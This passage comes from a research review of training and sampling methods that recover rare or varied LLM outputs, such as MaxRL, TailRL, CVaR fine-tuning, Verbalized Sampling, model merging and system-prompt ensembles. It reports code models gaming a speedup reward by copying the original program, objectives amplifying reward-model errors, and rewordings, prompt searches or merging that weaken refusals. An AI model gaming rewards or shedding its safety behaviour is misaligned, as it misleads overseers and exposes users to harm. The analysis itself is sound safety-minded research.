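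In the second experiment, models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With the top and bottom groups each covering 30% of the score range, the new method's lists had 74.6% more unique words than DPO's but scored 6.4% lower. When the original Llama model turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, the advantage in unique words shrank to 15%. The stories also scored slightly lower than those from the untrained model's own lists. The number of unique words only roughly measures variety of meaning, and neither experiment measured the quality of the best outputs.

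### Rewarding the best of many samples

The methods so far keep training from favouring some good answers at the expense of others. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduces MaxRL, which instead gives more weight to problems that the model rarely solves. Ordinary training on verifiable rewards maximises the probability $p$ of a correct answer, averaged over problems. MaxRL maximises $\log p$, so raising a success rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another from 25% to 50%.

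The logarithm also has an exact link to repeated sampling:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Each step of MaxRL therefore tries to improve pass@k for every $k$ at once, while ordinary training uses only the first term, pass@1.

In practice, the algorithm draws $N$ answers, adds up the updates from the correct ones, and divides by the number of correct answers instead of by $N$. With 16 samples, a single correct answer gets 16 times its usual weight, while 12 correct answers get 1.33 times each. If none is correct, there is no update, so the method optimises pass@k only up to about $k=N$. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 should get 1,000 times the usual weight, but with 16 samples it gets about 16 times.

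On mathematical problems with a perfect checker, MaxRL needed up to 20 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same success rate. MaxRL addresses the problem with Zhou's boundary prompts, where updates on easier problems can suppress a rare correct answer. It does not protect a rare method for a problem the model already solves another way, because it gives every correct answer to the same problem equal weight.

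Ramasubramanian and colleagues extend MaxRL to rewards that come in degrees. Let $U(\tau)$ be the upper tail as before, but with reward in place of quality. For rewards between 0 and 1, average reward is the area under $U$. Their method, Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning (TailRL), replaces $U$ with its logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\int_0^1 U(\tau)\,d\tau,\qquad J_{\text{tail}}=\int_0^1\log U(\tau)\,d\tau,\qquad \nabla J_{\text{tail}}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{best-of-}k$$

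This objective gives far more weight to high thresholds, because $U(\tau)$ is small there and a logarithm is more sensitive to changes in small values. It doesn't require choosing a threshold or a number of attempts in advance.

To estimate the update from a group of samples, the algorithm divides the credit for each threshold equally among the samples that exceed it. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. Three of them exceed every threshold up to 0.5, so each of the three gets $0.5/3=0.167$. Two exceed the thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6, so each gets another $0.1/2=0.05$. Only the best answer exceeds the thresholds above 0.6, so it gets all of the remaining 0.4. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average credit. Ordinary training also subtracts the group's average, but it gives each answer a quarter of its own reward.

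| Reward | TailRL credit | TailRL, minus average | Ordinary training, minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.250 | −0.131 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | −0.083 | −0.006 |
| 0.6 | 0.217 | −0.033 | +0.019 |
| 1 | 0.617 | +0.367 | +0.119 |

Ordinary training makes the answer with a reward of 0.6 more likely because that reward is above average. TailRL makes that answer less likely and pushes up the probability of the best answer about three times as strongly as ordinary training does.

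In the clearest experiment, Qwen3-1.7B rewrote slow C++ programs. The reward was the new program's speedup over the original, or zero if it failed any test. Before training, 74.4% of the rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Copying the original program always earns a reward of 1, and the models trained with GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm, both learned to do this. Over 98% of their programs passed the tests, but their best of 1,024 attempts averaged speedups of only 0.98 and 0.96, respectively. The model trained with TailRL wrote incorrect programs more often, but its best of 1,024 attempts averaged a speedup of 7.7.

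At the starting rate, 1,024 attempts would contain about 21 faster programs on average, although these would probably cluster on the easier problems. Ordinary training almost eliminated them, even though the reward came from tests rather than a person's preferences. The copying models did worse than TailRL even on average reward, scoring just under 1 against 2.92, probably because copying took over before the faster rewrites had appeared often enough. All the models trained for the same limited time, and TailRL was still improving at the end.

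In a maze task, some starting models found a shortest path only once in 10,000 attempts. TailRL could still train these models, helped by partial credit for getting close to the goal, but GRPO and RLOO did not do so reliably. On a task of clicking the right place in a screenshot, TailRL matched RLOO's success rate over 1,024 attempts with only eight attempts for a smaller model and four for a larger one. The two methods had similar success rates on the first attempt.

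TailRL has the same limit as MaxRL for very rare outputs. With 16 samples per prompt, it gives no threshold more than 16 times its ordinary weight, and an answer that occurs once in 10,000 samples appears in only about one in 600 of these groups.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, take a different approach and train for a chosen number of attempts. They weight each update by how much it would improve the final result. For reinforcement learning with pass@N, the weight is the derivative of pass@N with respect to $p$:

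$$w(p)=\frac{d}{dp}\Big[1-(1-p)^N\Big]=N(1-p)^{N-1}$$

With $N=64$, a problem that the model almost never solves gets a weight near 64, and one that it solves half the time gets a weight near zero. A related weight works for SFT. On the MATH problems, the SFT version trained for 64 attempts raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% and lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. These models trained on final answers without working, so the gain may come partly from spreading guesses over a larger number of plausible answers. With reinforcement learning, training for 16 attempts raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0%.

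The best-of-N version weights each sample by its rank in the batch. With $N=8$, a sample that beats 90% of the others gets a weight of about 3.8, and one at the median gets about 0.06. In a test on protein sequences, the reward had a low peak that was easy to reach and a higher one separated from it by poor sequences. Ordinary training settled on the low peak, while models trained for the best of several samples reached the high one. As in the code experiment, this training also raised the average, from 3.2 to as much as 9.8.

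### When a rare high score is a mistake

An objective that favours rare high scores does so whether or not the scores are deserved. In the example with four rewards, suppose the answer scoring 1 is nonsense that the reward model has misjudged. TailRL then pushes the model towards that answer three times as strongly as ordinary training does.

The problem gets worse as excellent answers get rarer. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is excellent and one in 1,000 is nonsense with the same top score. Nonsense then gets ten-elevenths of the extra weight on top scores and will probably crowd out the excellent answers. This is a realistic concern because reward models' scores often vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones, as Yano and colleagues found.

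The methods differ in how exposed they are to errors in the reward model. MARA gives no extra credit for how far an answer scores above the threshold, so a huge error brings no more benefit than a small one. But among answers above the threshold, it gives the largest bonus to the least likely text, which is often the strangest. Still, MARA's answers to users' prompts scored well with the second reward model.

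Lanchantin and colleagues used the same reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the training pairs for the word lists and to judge the results, so their scores can't show whether training exploited ArmoRM's errors. They did find one error, which was that ArmoRM didn't penalise lists that broke the five-word limit, so during testing they set those lists' scores to zero by hand.

A verifier reduces the risk because a wrong answer rarely gets a high score. If a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, only valid proofs earn the reward, so giving extra weight to rare successes is safe. This is why the strongest results for MaxRL and TailRL come from tasks with a checker, and why those results are weak evidence about how the same objectives would perform with a learned reward model.

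As with judge models, the verifier's error rate has to be much lower than the rate of real successes. A test suite that passes one wrong program in 100,000 is good enough when 2% of programs are real improvements, but not when only one in a million is. A program can also pass every test and be dangerous, because the tests check only whether it works.

### Training on the worst outcomes

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, turn to the other end of the distribution. Their objective uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages only the worst outcomes. If a fraction $f$ of the rewards are at or below $Q_f$, then

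$$\text{CVaR}_f=\mathbb{E}\big[r\mid r\le Q_f\big]$$

With $f=0.1$, the training objective is to raise only the average of the worst tenth of rewards. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses CVaR to measure how a model performs when outcomes are unfavourable.

When the update is applied to the worst half of the four rewards above, it makes the answer with a reward of 0 less likely and ignores the other three. It therefore gives an answer scoring 1 no more weight than one scoring 0.6. Training can still change the probability of both through the shared network, but this part of the objective does nothing to keep the better one from becoming less likely.

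Chaudhary and colleagues start with SFT on positive or non-toxic text. They then train on whole batches at first, so the model can learn from successes, and gradually narrow the updates to the worst samples. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the SFT version throughout. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-J models to continue film reviews positively and toxic web text without toxicity. Separate classifiers scored the results. The risk-averse models did better than models with ordinary preference training, with the largest gains on the most negative or toxic prompts.

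The worst samples in a mixed batch tend to come from the riskiest prompts, so this experiment mainly shows less harm on those prompts. It provides little evidence about rare harmful answers to ordinary prompts, which would seldom appear in a batch.

The examples also suggest that risk-averse training can favor positive sentiment over coherence. One prompt is a scathing film review that ends with "The plot was stupid. The acting", and the risk-averse model continues that the acting "was fantastic and I loved". The continuation gets a good score for sentiment but makes no sense as part of the review. A coherent negative continuation would be better writing but would get a low reward.

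### What the studies measured about harm

Of the eight methods, only risk-averse fine-tuning comes with a measurement of harmful outputs after training.

| Method | Measured after training | Harmful outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| MARA | Reward, variety, number of good molecules | No |
| Soft preference learning | Quality, variety, correct answers, range of political opinions | No |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | Reward, variety | No |
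| Inverse probability scaling | Valid hypotheses found, number of good molecules | No |
| MaxRL | Correct answers | No |
| TailRL | Reward, success rate, program speed | No |
| Compute-aligned training | Correct answers, protein reward | No |
| Risk-averse fine-tuning | Sentiment, toxicity | Yes |

The omission matters most for the methods that restore variety, because some of them would also restore harmful answers. Soft preference learning makes every rare answer more common relative to the most likely one. By this measure, an answer that standard training leaves a million times rarer than the most likely one becomes about 3.5 times more common at a global temperature of 1.1, 10 times at 1.2 and 1,000 times at 2. The increase is the same for an ingenious proof as for equally rare instructions for making a weapon. Slocum and colleagues could have measured this directly, because they trained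 some of their models on comparisons about harmlessness as well as helpfulness. One of their sample answers, at a global temperature of 2, supports a political claim with a quotation from Frantz Fanon that looks invented.

Inverse probability scaling could have a larger effect. Suppose ten good outcomes each have a reward of 1 and a harmful one has a reward of 0.1. If probabilities became proportional to reward, the harmful outcome would have a probability of about 1%, even if it started at one in a million. Only a reward of zero would remove it. Sinha and colleagues warn that their method can preserve undesirable outputs if the reward doesn't penalise them enough.

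Diverse Preference Optimization picks the most ordinary of the low-scoring answers as the rejected answer, which training makes less likely. It would therefore seldom pick a rare harmful answer, even if one appeared in the pool with a very low score.

TailRL does little to reduce rare harms, because the logarithm in its objective hardly changes when a probability is already close to 1. If harmful answers have a reward of 0 and all others have at least 0.5, cutting the harmful ones from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million raises the objective by only about 0.0005. Doubling the chance of a reward above 0.9, however rare such rewards are, raises the objective by at least 0.07. A developer who wants to reduce rare harms and keep rare high-value outputs could score harm separately, use TailRL's objective for quality, and add a CVaR penalty for the most harmful samples. None of these studies tried that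 combination.

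## Experiments that change prompting, sampling or the mix of models

Most users can't retrain a model with a different objective. Whether they can recover lost outputs in some other way depends on whether training destroyed the model's ability to produce them or only made them unlikely in reply to an ordinary prompt.

Language models give every possible text some probability, so in practice what matters is whether a different prompt, sampling rule or mix of models makes an output common enough to find. Angell and colleagues found that rewording harmful requests can have a very large effect and bring back outputs that training was meant to suppress. Rewording might also make some rare excellent answers much more common, but their result concerns harmful requests.

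### Why a higher temperature recovers little

Temperature is the usual setting for making a model's output more varied. If a token has probability $p_i$ at the standard temperature of 1, then at temperature $T$ it has probability

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model is about to write the key word of an answer. The usual word is $e^{14}$ (about 1.2 million) times as likely as a good alternative, and $e^{20}$ (about 500 million) times as likely as each of 100,000 nonsense tokens.

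| Temperature | Usual word | Good alternative | All nonsense tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98% | 1 in 1.2 million | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 1 in 13,000 | 14% |
| 2 | 18% | 1 in 6,100 | 82% |
| 17 | 0.003% | 1 in 70,000 | 99.995% |

At a temperature of 2, the alternative is about 200 times more common than at 1, but most of the probability goes to nonsense tokens. The same happens at many other positions, so the text becomes incoherent. A rule that excludes unlikely tokens would remove the nonsense, but usually the alternative too, because it is still 1,100 times less likely than the usual word.

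The gap of 14 comes from a real model. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found gaps between the top two options of 3.75 to over 16 on this logarithmic scale. With a gap of 14, a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the model's interface allows at most 2.

Raising the temperature helps more when the distribution is less sharply peaked. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, sampling at a slightly higher temperature produced more correct solutions to hard maths problems. Turning off a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably restore useful variety.

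### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then called it 200 times. It answered A every time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

The same model could describe the distributions accurately in a single answer. Error here is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. Over five tasks, the average error was 0.52 for repeated sampling and 0.03 for descriptions. However, the prompt had stated the target, so an accurate description could be little more than a copy.

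Their test on opinion surveys is more informative, because the model had to supply the distribution itself. For each of 100 questions, GPT-4o answered as 100 people with different backgrounds, and the error against real survey results was 0.46. Asking it once for the share of the population that would give each answer cut the error to 0.22. The model therefore still had information about the less common answers it rarely gave.

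Jang and colleagues also measured the sampling error at successive stages of training OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. The error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after training on verifiable rewards. SFT and DPO each account for just over 40% of the increase. But the base models in the study were also unreliable samplers, and all of them failed on both targets with five unequal options.

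Users who need separate answers can shuffle the order of the options and vary the phrasing from call to call. When tested, this reduced the survey error from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost, and increased the unpredictability of the answers about six times as much as raising the temperature to 1.5 did.

These experiments measure how often a model picks each of a few listed options. They don't cover exceptional or harmful answers. Jang and colleagues also note that their remedies can't add options the model's expectations exclude.

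### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the loss of variety to typicality bias. To get more varied text, their method, Verbalized Sampling, replaces a request such as "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and their probabilities. The idea is that a model with reduced variety gives its most typical reply to any prompt, but the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set.

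A reply that lists answers with their probabilities can provably reproduce the base model's whole distribution if it includes every possible answer with the right probability. The writing experiments, however, asked for only five answers at a time, and an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would almost never belong in a faithful list of five. Users can ask for answers with probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01, which increased variety in tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But those probabilities are the model's own guesses and may be far from the real ones.

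The main experiments used about ten models. The table gives average scores out of 100, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet judging quality.

| Task and measure | One answer per call | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories, diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes, diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
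| Jokes, quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

Diversity rose a lot and quality fell slightly. Asking for a list produced between 59% and 89% of the gain in diversity, so adding probabilities contributed less. The probabilities mattered more when people rated how different two stories were on a four-point scale. The average rating was 2.74 for separate answers, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities.

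Prompting with Verbalized Sampling also recovered more than half of the diversity that the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 lost in training. With ordinary prompts, diversity was 22.5 for the base model and 5.3 after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, the DPO model scored about 15, two-thirds of the base model's level.

There is much less evidence about the best outputs. The closest test used 300 factual questions and measured how often at least one of five answers was right. This rose from 43.0% to 44.8%, and from 47.3% to 48.5% when the models reasoned step by step first. Five answers are too few to reveal rare successes, and average quality scores for poems and jokes can't show whether the best ones improved.

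Unlike most work on restoring variety, this study included a safety test. On 353 harmful requests to six models, the average refusal rate was 98.2% with ordinary prompts and 97.5% with Verbalized Sampling. Zhang and colleagues report that the difference isn't statistically significant and conclude that the method preserves safety. But the share of requests that the models didn't refuse rose from 1.8% to 2.6%, and the test is too small to rule out a real increase of that size. An average refusal rate is also a poor measure of rare harmful outputs, as Angell and colleagues' larger samples showed.

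### When instructions stop working

A user who knows what kind of answer is missing can ask for it directly. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether that still works after training in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They distinguished a model's default answers to a neutral prompt from its steerability, which is how well it follows an instruction to answer from a particular point of view.

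The study used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. It trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side, then tested them on new dilemmas. A dilemma counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer under each of two opposing instructions, so a model that always gave the same answer would score zero.

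SFT shifted the models' default answers almost completely to the trained side early in the first pass through the data. Steerability was high at first but declined as training continued. DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model had the same effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the loss of steerability worse. Steerability lasted longer in free-form answers, and some models could still argue for the other side after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions.

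Most failures happened on dilemmas where the model could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view. The researchers therefore took Llama models whose steerability had fallen to nearly zero and briefly trained them to identify the answer that matched each view. Both recognition and steerability rose above 90% on new dilemmas, while the models' default answers mostly stayed on the side that the earlier training had favored.

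A few updates are unlikely to have taught the models the missing views from scratch, so a model can still be capable of an output that a plain instruction fails to produce. However, the prompts for the two tasks were worded alike, and Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from this similarity. The experiment also concerns ordinary opinions that are easy to describe in a prompt, whereas nobody can describe the central idea of an undiscovered proof to ask for it.

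They didn't measure harmful outputs, but brief training may bring those back as well, as the DPO results in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* suggest.

### Combining a base model with its chat version

Anyone with the weights of both the base model and the finished chat model can combine them. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) took the first layers from the chat model and the rest from the base model, without further training. They tried every split for 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts per task.

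At almost every split, the merged model's answers varied more in meaning than the chat model's. With Llama 2, quality generally rose towards the chat model's level as more layers came from the chat model, so changing the split adjusts the balance between the base and chat models. In most comparisons, merging also gave better combinations of variety and quality than changing the temperature. For variety of meaning in Qwen 2.5, though, merging was no better than sampling from the base model at different temperatures.

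The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers gave the chat models plain text instead of the chat format they were trained on, which probably explains why Qwen's chat model did worse than its base model. They also compared 27 or 31 merged models with only 11 temperatures, using a main measure that tends to favour the method with more settings. This advantage doesn't explain the whole result, because for at least 30 of the 31 merged Llama models, no tested temperature matched both the variety of wording and the quality.

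Sumita and colleagues measured quality only for translations and summaries, and averaged it over all ten answers. These tasks reward faithfulness more than originality, and the average doesn't show whether the best answer improved. They didn't measure harmful outputs, but they warn that merged models may lose some of the chat model's safety behaviour. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes a related method that keeps the two models separate and combines them as they generate text.

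### Evolving a set of system prompts

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen and colleagues search for ten system prompts that make one model behave in ten different ways, then pick one at random for each answer. They call this system prompt ensemble optimization (SEPO).

In each round, a second language model proposes new prompts and revises promising ones. The program discards any that lower the quality of sample answers too much. It then keeps the remaining prompt that makes the model behave most differently from how it behaves under the default prompt and those already chosen. The search uses only five example tasks and takes less than half an hour on two consumer graphics cards.

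They tested the method on three chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives averages over four sets of tasks.

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 3.72 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 2.35 | 2.38 | 3.67 |
| Ten prompts without a search | 3.50 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| SEPO | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

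Ten prompts written without any search gave about two-thirds of the gain in diversity and nearly 90% of the gain in novelty, with a smaller loss of quality. Novelty here means distance from the model's own ordinary answers, not originality as a person would judge it. Verbalized Sampling lost much more quality than in Zhang and colleagues' tests, probably because the models tested here are smaller.

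Chen and colleagues come closer than the other studies to counting good unusual answers. On one set of open-ended requests, they measured the share of answers scoring at least 3 for both quality and novelty. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 56.9% with SEPO and 51.8% with ten prompts chosen from 640 candidates for their varied wording. But a quality score of 3 means only that an answer is competent and on task, and more than half the answers met both thresholds, so this share doesn't measure the upper tail.

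The evaluation didn't cover harm. The search deliberately moves the model away from its default behaviour, which includes refusing dangerous requests. The quality check might not detect a change in refusals, because it uses creative and mathematical tasks.

### A varied generator behind a strict selector

All these methods lower average quality in at least some tests, but that matters less if a selector discards the bad answers. It therefore makes sense to let a model with varied outputs write many candidates and to release only those that pass a strict check. The proofs of October and November 2026 show how much a long search can achieve when a proof checker can verify the result.

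The arrangement depends heavily on how often the selector accepts wrong answers. If a fraction $p$ of candidates are right, and the selector accepts a fraction $r$ of the right ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If 20% of a model's programs are correct, 83% of the accepted programs will be correct. If only 5% are correct, 51% of the accepted programs will be. A model that gets 90% right on its first attempt is better than either, however many times the weaker models try.

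Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. On two sets of programming problems with incomplete tests, they also found that less accurate models had more of their wrong programs accepted. This matters when a base model is the generator, because its extra variety can include more errors that get past the tests. On a problem that the model can't solve, each further attempt only adds another chance for a wrong program to pass. When accepting a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

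If the selector rejects nine out of ten excellent answers at random, drawing ten times as many samples makes up for it. But more samples won't recover a kind of answer that the selector always rejects, such as proofs in an unfamiliar style.

Harm should be checked separately. Suppose a varied generator produces an excellent answer once in 10,000 samples and a harmful one once in 1,000, and a safety filter misses 1% of the harmful ones. About 1 in 100,000 samples is then harmful and passes the filter. If a reward model picks the best of 1,000 samples and ranks excellent answers first, the user gets an excellent answer about 9.5% of the time. But if it ranks harmful answers first, the user gets a harmful one about 1% of the time, roughly 1,000 times the rate for a single filtered sample. A filter that seems adequate for single answers may therefore be far too weak for a large search. A proof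 checker largely avoids this problem, provided the search runs in isolation.

It is also unclear which model should generate the attempts. A base model may produce more unusual ideas, but on most tasks the finished Olmo 3 models still solved more problems within 16 attempts. If both models are available and cost about the same to run, splitting the attempts equally between them is a sensible precaution, because nobody has to know beforehand which is better. With a reliable checker, this needs at most twice as many attempts as using the better model alone.
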